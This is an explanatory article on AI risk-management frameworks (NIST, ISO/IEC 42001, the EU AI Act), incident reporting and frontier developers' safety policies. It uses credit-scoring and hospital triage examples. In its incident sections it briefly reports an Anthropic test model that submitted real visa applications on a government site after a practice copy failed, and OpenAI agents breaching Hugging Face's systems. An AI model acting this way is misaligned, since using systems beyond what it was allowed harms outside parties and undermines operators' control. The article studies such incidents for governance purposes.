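# AI risk-management frameworks, checklists and incident sharing

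## What risk frameworks and incident reports do

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm and making that harm less likely or less severe. AI incident reporting means recording an event after something has gone wrong and telling a company, a regulator or the public about it. Organisations that build or use AI manage risk with frameworks, which set out how to find, assess, reduce and monitor risks, and with checklists, which break the work into steps that staff confirm one by one. They report incidents under various voluntary schemes and a small but growing number of laws.

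### Hazard, harm, risk and control

One example is Earnest Operations, a private US student loan company that uses software models to score applicants and offers better interest rates to those with higher scores. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that Earnest would pay $2.5 million to resolve allegations of unfair lending (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement contains no admission.

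One of them concerned a single input to the model that Earnest used for refinancing student loans. The US Department of Education publishes a "cohort default rate" for each college, the share of its former students who fail to repay their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's model used the rate for an applicant's college to calculate part of the applicant's score. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points.

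Safety engineers have settled words for the parts of this story. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The college default rate was the hazard. The harm, if the allegations are right, was a refused loan or a dearer one. (The guide's own definition of harm stops at injury and at damage to property or the environment, which suits toasters better than credit scores. Definitions written for AI usually add violations of rights.)

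Suppose a lender scores 10,000 people a year, and a bad input pushes 1 in 100 of them into a loan that costs them $2,000 extra. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $2,000, or $200,000 a year. A test that catches half of the bad scores in time halves the probability, leaving 50 people affected a year. A letter giving applicants the true reason for the decision lets some contest it early, which might cut the average cost to $1,200. Both measures are controls, meaning technical or organisational steps that lower a risk. Together they reduce the expected harm to 50 × $1,200, or $60,000 a year, which is the residual risk.

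Few real risks can be calculated this way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Framing Risk* (2023), lists the lack of agreed and reliable measurements as one of the main difficulties in managing AI risk. Nobody has a common scale for comparing the harm of a more expensive loan with that of an act of racial discrimination.

ISO/IEC rank controls in order of preference. Changing the design to remove the hazard comes first, then adding guards, and last relying on information for the user. They prefer this order because a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas guards fail or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. The Earnest settlement contains all three levels. Earnest may no longer use the college default rate in any model (design), must test its models every year for unfair outcomes (a guard), and must give specific and accurate reasons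 in its refusal letters (information).

The allegations also illustrate why guards rank second. Earnest had a written rule that its compliance officer should receive a certificate of legal compliance for every new lending criterion. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received one.

Removing one bad input does not remove the risk. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records, which lenders also use to judge applicants, can act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS reported in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). ISO/IEC hold that every product carries some residual risk, so "safe" means only that the risk has been reduced to a level society tolerates. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire by drawing money and attention away from the worst hazards. If some incidents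 will happen whatever the precautions, organisations need a way to learn from them, which is the basic case for incident reporting.

### Who can enforce what

Earnest has to run its new testing programme because it signed a settlement that the state can enforce in court. If a consultant had recommended the same programme, Earnest could have ignored the advice. Documents about AI risk often look alike in content but differ greatly in how binding they are.

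NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which more than 240 organisations helped to develop, is voluntary and leaves a good deal to the user's judgement. In *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists what an organisation should do, NIST notes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, is much closer to a checklist. It covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. Its ten practices are divided into numbered steps, and a team can use them to confirm, for instance, that an agent's network access runs through a monitored gateway.

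| Instrument | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: a broad value that governments or companies endorse | OECD AI Principles (2019) | Nobody directly; governments can only press one another |
| Voluntary framework: a method for managing risk | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Nobody, unless a contract, law or settlement makes it compulsory |
| Certifiable standard: requirements that an outside auditor can check | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI within an organisation | The auditor, who can refuse or withdraw the certificate; customers, who can insist on one |
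| Law: duties with penalties attached | EU AI Act (2024) | The European Commission's AI Office, national authorities and courts |
| Checklist: steps to confirm one by one | The numbered steps of the federal key practices (2026) | Whoever adopts it, usually a manager or a customer |

The rows overlap. Under the settlement, Earnest's programme must reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" for AI risk management. The text names no framework, but a company in that position would be unwise to ignore the best-known one, so a voluntary document gains some legal weight.

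Laws can also lose force when agencies stop enforcing them. Much of the Massachusetts case relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it falls harder on a protected group. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims, in line with other federal agencies, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. That leaves more of the enforcement to the states. Massachusetts had challenged the use of the college default rate both as a breach of federal credit law and as an unfair practice under its own consumer-protection statute, which does not depend on federal agencies for enforcement.

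### The organisations involved

Developers build AI systems and deployers use them in their work. EU law calls the developer a "provider" once it puts a system on the market under its own name. Earnest was both developer and deployer of the models it built itself. More often, a bank or hospital buys a system from somebody else. NIST points out that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, while deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered.

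Several public bodies write the rules or the vocabulary. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidance that it cannot enforce. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies that usually works on technology with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote the first AI principles that governments adopted together and tracks AI incidents in the news. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

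In the United States, much of the binding law comes from the states. California requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to report certain incidents. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). METR, a non-profit research group and one of the best-known outside evaluators, tests what frontier models can do and how well their developers' safeguards work. It depends on the developers for access and cannot make them change anything.

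### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit people had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

A failure at Equifax, a large US credit bureau, illustrates the difference. For three weeks in 2022, a coding error led the company to give lenders inaccurate credit scores, and it has agreed to pay $100 million to settle the consumers' lawsuit, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. If an engineer had spotted the error before the first score went out, it would have been a near miss. The faulty code and the weakness in testing that let it through would have been the same.

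Official and academic definitions agree on the idea and disagree about where to put the line:

- Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, the OECD's paper on the subject, reserve "incident" for events that led to actual harm. They class near misses as "AI hazards", a wider use of the word than ISO/IEC's.
- Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, alongside events that did cause harm.
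- NIST, NSA and CISA do not require harm at all. Their "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company feels the effects.

One event can therefore carry three labels. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Under the federal definition, this looks like a control incident. Under Wei and Heim's, it would be a near-miss incident. Under the OECD's, it is probably only a hazard,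 since it is hard to identify anyone it harmed. Anyone comparing incident counts from different sources needs to know which definition each source used.

Aviation and other safety-critical fields collect reports of both accidents and near misses. Crashes are rare, so investigators have few to study, and the weaknesses behind a crash have often appeared before on flights that landed normally. Near misses reveal those weaknesses more often and without loss of life. As Hoefer puts it, "The accident tells you what failed once", while close calls can show what nearly fails repeatedly. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes run by the US Federal Aviation Administration for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others.

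Near misses are harder to collect, though, because people outside the organisation may never learn of them. In a 2024 study of incident reporting, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. For AI, it recommended combining compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from anyone who knows of an event, and reports from the public and journalists.

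### From framework to incident and back

Before launch, a team uses a risk framework to predict what could go wrong. It lists the hazards it can think of, estimates the risks and chooses controls. An incident report then provides evidence of what happened, including any hazards the team missed and any controls it documented but never implemented. A good investigation explains why these problems arose and leads to changes in the controls or the framework before the next launch.

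The Earnest settlement requires one company to follow this loop. Staff must have a way to raise concerns about biased models without reprisal. A credible employee complaint, a model update or a change in regulators' guidance can count as a "trigger event", which sets off extra testing outside the annual schedule. Earnest must also keep the inputs, the model's prediction and the final decision for each application, together with the repayment history of any loan that followed. An investigator would need those records to work out what had gone wrong.

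The same case shows how long it can take for companies to learn from each other's problems. Earnest stopped using the college default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017, but other lenders did not get an explanation of the problem until the settlement, almost eight years later. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and without such tests a company has no findings to report.

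Incidents can feed into guidance faster at national level. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October 2026. Within days, Hoefer writes, a new White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and the three federal agencies published their key practices in mid-October. The agencies had presumably begun drafting earlier, so the timing does not prove that the disclosure prompted the guidance. But the guidance addresses the kind of failure Anthropic had described. Its steps include mapping unauthorised channels to outside systems and checking containment before an agent resumes work.

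Hoefer expects that as such reports accumulate, they will also help people outside the companies concerned. Evaluators would learn which behaviour to test for, and insurers would learn which controls reduce losses. He sees legal risk as the main obstacle. A candid report about what failed, and when the company knew, is just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor, so companies have a reason to write less.

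### A short history

AI risk frameworks came before mandatory incident reporting. OECD governments adopted their AI principles in May 2019. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, opened in 2020, when no government was systematically gathering such records. In January 2023, NIST published its framework and the OECD formally set up an expert group to design a common way of reporting incidents. That August, China began requiring providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and Wei and Heim found that as of July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The EU's duties for the most capable models took effect the following month. California enacted its own law, SB 53, in September 2025, and since January 2026 developers of frontier models have had to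 report critical safety incidents to the state. The federal key practices of October 2026 are voluntary, but the White House task force has begun designing a process for companies to notify federal officials of incidents.

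## What a general AI risk framework asks an organisation to do

A general AI risk framework applies to AI systems of any kind, from a spam filter to a program that decides which patient sees a doctor first. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers many of the same topics, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The EU AI Act legally requires a similar process for the systems it classes as high-risk.

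An invented example makes all three easier to follow. Suppose a hospital buys a model that sorts patients as they arrive in the emergency department. A nurse types a few lines about each patient, and the model labels the patient as urgent or able to wait. It handles 40,000 patients a year, of whom 2%, or 800, are urgent. It labels 5% of those 800 as able to wait, so it misses 40 urgent patients a year.

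### The four functions

NIST divides the work into 72 subcategories under four functions: Govern (19), Map (18), Measure (22) and Manage (13). Each subcategory describes a result, such as a completed test or a documented decision. The organisation can choose which subcategories to attempt and how to achieve them. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, start on Map, continue to Measure and Manage, and repeat the process as they learn more.

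Govern concerns the whole organisation. One subcategory reads "Executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks". In the hospital, that means the medical director approves the triage model, rather than the IT manager who signed the purchase order. Other subcategories cover staff training, an inventory of the AI systems in use and a plan for retiring them safely. Because the hospital bought its model from a vendor, it also needs a contingency plan for failures in other companies' systems, including what the nurses will do if the model stops working outside office hours.

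In Map, the hospital works out what the model is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. One subcategory reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", so the hospital sets the highest miss rate it will accept at 5% and writes it down. Another covers the "Likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", and NIST lists public incident reports among the evidence to use. If another hospital has reported trouble with a similar model, that report should be taken into account at this stage. Map ends with an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

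Measure is the testing function, and it starts with choosing a metric. Overall accuracy is useless here, because a model that labelled every patient as able to wait would be right 98% of the time and still miss all 800 urgent cases. The miss rate is a better metric. The hospital then tests for the qualities NIST expects of trustworthy AI, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. For safety, NIST looks for a demonstration that the system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". The model misses 40 of the 800 urgent cases, which is exactly the 5% the hospital tolerates, so it passes.

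Whether 5% is good depends on how many urgent patients the nurses missed without the model. If they used to miss 7%, or 56 a year, the model saves 16 people a year from a dangerous wait, but if they missed 3%, it exposes 16 more people a year to one. NIST lists the need for a human baseline as one of the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because people and AI systems do the same task differently and few organisations kept good records of how people did it.

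Manage covers what the hospital does about the risks it has found. NIST gives four options for a high-priority risk: "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". The hospital could improve the model, make the vendor share the cost of errors, decide against using the model, or accept that it will miss some cases. It must also weigh alternatives without AI, such as hiring another triage nurse. If it goes ahead, another subcategory calls for a working way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" the system, and for clear responsibility for doing so. At this hospital, any nurse can overrule a label and the senior doctor on shift can turn the model off.

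### A gap inside the average

A year after launch, a nurse mentions that patients who need an interpreter seem to come back sicker than others. The hospital goes through the year's records and finds 800 urgent patients, 80 of whom needed an interpreter. The model missed 12 of those 80, or 15%, and 28 of the other 720, or 3.9%. At the lower rate, it would have missed about three of the patients who needed an interpreter. The hospital's monthly report has shown 5% all along because it combines the two groups, with 40 missed out of 800.

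The vendor's test before launch had little chance of finding this. Suppose it used the records of 2,000 past patients. About 40 would have been urgent, and about four of those would have needed an interpreter. With a true miss rate of 15%, the model would have had a 52% chance (0.85⁴) of getting all four right, giving it a perfect record for the group it served worst. Even a full year of data leaves some doubt, because 12 misses out of 80 fits a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 24%. But 9% is still well above the hospital's limit.

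| Function | Relevant subcategories | What the hospital now has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Collecting feedback from outside the team that runs the system (5.1); executive responsibility (2.3) | Get the nurse's remark to someone who can order a review, and have the medical director own the decision that follows |
| Map | Risk tolerance (1.5); likelihood and size of each impact (5.1) | Add patients who need an interpreter to the list of affected groups, and decide whether the 5% limit applies to each group or only to the average |
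| Measure | Fairness and bias (2.11); monitoring in use (2.4) | Calculate the miss rate by language as well as overall, and keep the results |
| Manage | Choosing a response (1.3); switching systems off (2.4); communicating incidents and errors (4.3) | Fix, restrict or stop the model, and tell the vendor, the staff and the patients concerned |

A weakness of the fairness subcategory is that it asks the hospital to evaluate fairness and bias "as identified in the map function". If nobody thought of language during Map, the hospital could test for differences by age and sex, file the results and satisfy the wording without finding the gap. NIST's main protection against this is to recommend a diverse team and consultation with users and affected communities, in the hope that one of them will think of the interpreter, as a nurse eventually did.

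The four response options now have different consequences. If 2% of the group's patients are urgent, the same rate as for everyone else, its 80 urgent cases come from about 4,000 patients a year. The hospital could have nurses assess all 4,000 without the model. If the nurses miss 5% of the urgent cases, the group's misses fall from 12 to four and the hospital's total falls from 40 to 32. At five minutes a patient, this takes about 333 hours of nursing time a year. The hospital could instead wait for the vendor to retrain the model, which would require no extra resources from the hospital but would leave the patients exposed in the meantime. NIST provides a sensible list of questions to guide this choice, but no rule for making it.

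### The Generative AI Profile and later revisions

The 2023 framework was general enough to cover chatbots but contained little guidance specific to them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), commonly called the Generative AI Profile, added that guidance. A profile applies the framework's functions and subcategories to one setting or technology. This one defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions to address them.

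Some of the 12 risks involve people using the technology to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit security flaws, spread disinformation, copy protected work, or produce hateful or abusive material. Others arise in ordinary use, including leaks of personal data, bias, environmental harm and components of unknown origin. Two that matter especially in a hospital are "confabulation", which means confidently producing false content, and "human-AI configuration", which includes people's tendency to rely on a system too much.

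Suppose the hospital adds a language model that summarises each patient's medical history for the triage nurse. NIST describes almost this case, in which a false summary could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. The hospital's existing test would not catch an invented allergy, since it only counts wrong labels. As the summaries get better, the nurses may also stop reading the full notes, which would weaken the human check.

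The profile also addresses when a gap between groups counts as a harm, a question raised by the interpreter case. NIST concedes that the right baseline can be hard to choose. Its examples are cases in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without AI. By that test, if nurses working alone would have missed four of the 80 patients, eight of the model's 12 misses are extra harm. If the nurses would also have missed 12, the model has not made the group worse off, though its benefits are spread very unevenly.

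NIST's working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, the origin of digital content, and incident disclosure. It left out risks that were still speculative in mid-2024, and parts of the profile are now out of date. For instance, NIST cited studies that found language models gave little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack, but they tested models that are now several generations old.

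In December 2025, NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and stopping attacks that use AI. Despite the similar name, it belongs to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released for public comment a draft successor to the AI Risk Management Framework itself, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use. The graphic accompanying the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

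The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. In the 2023 version, one category of Govern concerns workforce diversity and one subcategory of Measure concerns environmental impact, so both could be cut. The plan did not single out fairness testing, which would protect the patients who need an interpreter. But gaps affecting such patients could become harder to find if the advice to assemble a diverse team disappears.

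### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate means

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its work. ISO has long had such standards for quality and information security, and many companies already hold certificates for them. The AI standard has the same structure, with seven clauses of requirements that form a cycle:

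- Clause 4, context: decide which activities and systems the management system will cover.
- Clause 5, leadership: adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: assess the risks, choose how to treat them, and assess the system's effects on people and society.
- Clause 7, support: provide money, competent staff and records.
- Clause 8, operation: carry out the plans and repeat the assessments.
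- Clause 9, performance evaluation: monitor results, run internal audits and put the findings before senior management.
- Clause 10, improvement: correct what went wrong, and start again.

Annex A adds 38 controls on topics such as data quality, event logs, supplier responsibilities and incident communication. An organisation does not have to use all of them. It compares the controls it has chosen with the annex and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it applies and gives a reason for each one it leaves out.

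ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps heavily with NIST's framework. In a crosswalk, a table that matches one document's requirements to another's, NIST pairs its fairness subcategory with the controls in the standard's final draft for assessing effects on individuals, groups and society. A triage vendor that follows the standard would therefore be most likely to find the interpreter problem during the impact assessment.

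ISO does not issue certificates itself. The vendor hires an independent certification body, whose auditors first read the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether practice matches the documents. They return for shorter checks each year and repeat the full audit every three years. At the triage vendor, they would ask for the risk assessment, find out who approved it and whether that person was competent to do so, and check how a few complaints were handled. They should catch a written rule that staff don't follow, as was allegedly the case with Earnest's rule on certifying new lending criteria.

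The auditors do not retest the model. A vendor could hold a valid certificate while its model missed 15% of urgent patients who need an interpreter, as long as it had assessed the risk by its own criteria and its managers had accepted the result. The certificate also covers only the activities the vendor chose to include, which might be one product or one office. Auditors check samples, so they can miss problems even within that scope. A hospital that wants to know how the model performs should ask for the test results for each patient group, which a certified vendor is more likely to be able to find.

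ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance that adapts ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, to AI. It contains no requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it, but they can use it to carry out the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

### The binding version in the EU

The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Once the duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, a vendor that sells the triage model in the EU will have to comply, as its provider, with Article 9 on risk management and Article 17 on quality management. The hospital, as a deployer, has separate, lighter duties, such as monitoring the system and following the instructions for use.

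Under Article 9, the provider must run a documented risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must also check the data that come back from customers for further risks, and adopt measures to address the risks it finds. These measures follow the same order of preference as the ISO/IEC safety guide, with design changes first and a last step that can include training for the deployer. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

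Two of the Act's provisions apply directly to the interpreter case. The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, so it cannot measure a 15% miss rate and then set 15% as the target. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The Act does not identify patients who need an interpreter as vulnerable, but a vendor would struggle to argue otherwise.

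Article 17, much like Govern, covers the organisation around the system. The provider needs written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. It also needs an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The Article 9 process must be part of these arrangements. A small provider may do all this on a smaller scale if it still provides the level of protection the Act requires.

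When the hospital tells the vendor about the 12 missed patients, the vendor has to feed the information back into its Article 9 process and deal with the risk. If it does not, a national authority can order it to correct or withdraw the system, and fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. NIST's framework is voluntary and provides for neither orders nor fines.

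For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider assesses its own compliance before it sells the system, so enforcement afterwards may be the first outside check. Triage software may also count as a medical device, in which case an outside body often has to review it. A company that volunteers for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can therefore face more outside scrutiny of its procedures before launch than one that only obeys the Act. The certificate does not by itself prove compliance with either article.

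### Evidence that the frameworks work

There is little evidence about these frameworks, even about how many organisations use them. A company can adopt NIST's framework without telling anyone. NIST points readers to examples of organisations that use it, but those that tried it and gave up have little reason to say so. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves more records because a certification body issues each certificate, but counting certificates would still measure only adoption.

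Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, compared the text of more than 40 laws, standards and guidance documents, including NIST's framework and the EU AI Act. They found that regulators describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little practical guidance on carrying one out. In the triage example, NIST tells the hospital to evaluate fairness, but not how many patients who need an interpreter the test must include for the result to be meaningful. With only four such patients, the result means almost nothing. Kyrychenko and colleagues studied texts, so their work does not show whether organisations that follow the documents have fewer incidents than those that do not.

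NIST says that using its framework will not on its own produce the accountability, culture and incentives that risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior leaders. This dependence on leadership makes the framework's effect harder to study. A hospital whose leaders care about safety is more likely to adopt a framework, but also more likely to have safe systems without one, so a simple comparison of adopters with everyone else would make the framework look more effective than it is.

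A better study would follow similar hospitals that adopted a framework at different times and count missed patients the same way at each. To detect a fall in the miss rate from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need roughly 900 urgent patients before adoption and 900 after. The invented hospital would take a little over a year to see each group. In practice researchers would need more patients, because hospitals differ and change other things at the same time. Getting hospitals to count their misses at all is harder than finding enough patients, because the records of a patient whom the model wrongly labelled as able to wait look much like those of a patient who could.

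### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation could work through all 72 subcategories and still run a dangerous system if it set its limit high enough. The hospital could set a limit of 15% for patients who need an interpreter, measure 15% and meet its own limit. The definition also doesn't address the fact that patients bear most of the risk under a limit the hospital sets.

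NIST says that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use. A 5% miss rate would be unacceptable in a smoke alarm but hardly noticeable in a program that recommends films. Even within one emergency department, a stricter limit on misses has drawbacks. To cut its misses from 40 to 10, the model might have to label 8,000 patients a year as urgent instead of 2,000, and the people who really were urgent would then wait behind thousands who were not. A single limit for all AI systems, or even for all hospitals, would be wrong most of the time.

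This is a good argument against one universal number, but it does not show that each organisation should choose its own. Somebody else could set limits for particular uses, and NIST accepts this when it tells organisations to follow their sector's risk criteria where these exist. Bank regulators already do some of this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has a supervisory framework for its examiners that covers uses as different as credit decisions and customer service, and includes an illustrative method for sorting banks' AI systems into risk tiers (OCC, 2026). However, sorting systems into tiers does not set a maximum error rate for each system.

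The EU AI Act doesn't set a numerical limit either. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the provider makes the first judgement and an authority may later disagree. NIST does set a kind of upper limit: where severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. Every triage system, human or not, sends some urgent patients to the waiting room, and NIST does not say whether 12 a year, which sounds severe, would be too many.

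Even without agreement on a number, the hospital could solve some of the problem by setting its limit before it sees any results, applying it to each group of patients separately and publishing it. The hospital could easily write a limit of 15% for people who need an interpreter in an internal document, but it would find that limit very hard to defend in public.

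## Frameworks for the most capable models

A hospital can set a numerical tolerance for missed patients because it has 40,000 cases a year to learn from. Developers of frontier models worry about events that have never happened, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. They have no past cases from which to calculate a probability, so they watch for dangerous capabilities instead. At least 12 companies have published frontier safety frameworks, in which they name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise certain safeguards if a model has them.

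These frameworks leave out most of what NIST's covers because the developers wrote them only for catastrophes. They do not apply to an unfair credit score or a wrong triage label, however many people it affects.

### If-then rules

Most frameworks rest on a rule of the form "if a model can do X, we will not go further without Y". The developer chooses a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, and sets a threshold for how much of it is too much. It then tests each new model. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to delay training or release until the promised safeguards are in place.

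The rule depends on the quality of the test. A clean record on a small test proves little, as with the triage vendor's four interpreter cases. Models also do badly when testers give them poor tools or too little time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and reports that seven address this problem through "capability elicitation", a serious effort to draw out a model's best performance. Even then a test can miss something, so a cautious developer acts once it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the line.

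### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development. In each, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it would make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it would open unprecedented ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. For Critical models, the 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

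A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On August 6, 2026, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra met this definition. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

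OpenAI was also dealing with an incident in which its agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by August 18. OpenAI had added monitoring that increased the computing needed to run the model by about 20%.

On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. The stronger safeguards address the risk that a customer uses the model to attack somebody and the risk that the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. OpenAI launched the model later that month as GPT-6 Astra, less than eight weeks after the first warning.

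OpenAI tested the model, classified it, put safeguards in place and then released it, which is the right order. It is harder to tell from outside whether OpenAI obeyed the rule about halting. It seems to have been working out the safeguards for a Critical model when it already had such a model, which the rule was meant to prevent.

### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
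|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical, in three tracked areas | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels, in several areas | Fixed safety levels until February 2026; now mainly regular risk reports |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | An internal governance body, which reviews a safety case | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; outsiders review some risk reports |
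| Allowance for rivals | May relax its requirements if a rival has released a similar model | Says that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them | Sets out separate commitments that depend on what competitors do |

Of the other two companies, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the framework closest to OpenAI's. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* originally had one kind of threshold, the Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 the company added a lower one, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but not yet critical. A model that reaches the lower level gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, which gives staff some practice before a model reaches the critical level.

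The same update raised the protection for models that criminals or terrorists might misuse, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new standard starts from the second level of a security scale devised by RAND, a US research organisation, and adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. It is not presented as enough to stop a state intelligence service, which is a harder opponent.

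Google DeepMind's governance body must approve a safety case before a model's broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. The people who want to release the model have to show that it is safe, whereas a test for a dangerous capability can leave the people who want to stop the release to show that it is dangerous.

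Anthropic started with the strictest version of the if-then rule and has moved furthest from it. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, matched levels of capability with required protections called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that general promise. It now offers to hold back unilaterally only in narrower circumstances, which depend largely on whether it has a lead over its competitors.

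Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is built around a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports, and the notes on AI Safety Levels have moved to an appendix. In a risk report, a company can weigh all the evidence about its models together, including evidence nobody anticipated when setting a threshold. But an outsider can no longer tell in advance from the policy what would make Anthropic stop.

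The allowances for rivals share a rationale. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people attack hospitals' computers, holding back a similar model protects very few hospitals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model for this reason, on the conditions that it say so publicly, satisfy itself that the release did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

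The reasoning is sound for one company and one release, but it works badly as a policy for everyone. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can in effect set the standard for the rest.

### What the law now requires

California and the EU both now expect developers of frontier models to have a framework, but of the two only California requires them to publish the framework itself.

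California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside experts and protects its models from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

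California's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only California's.

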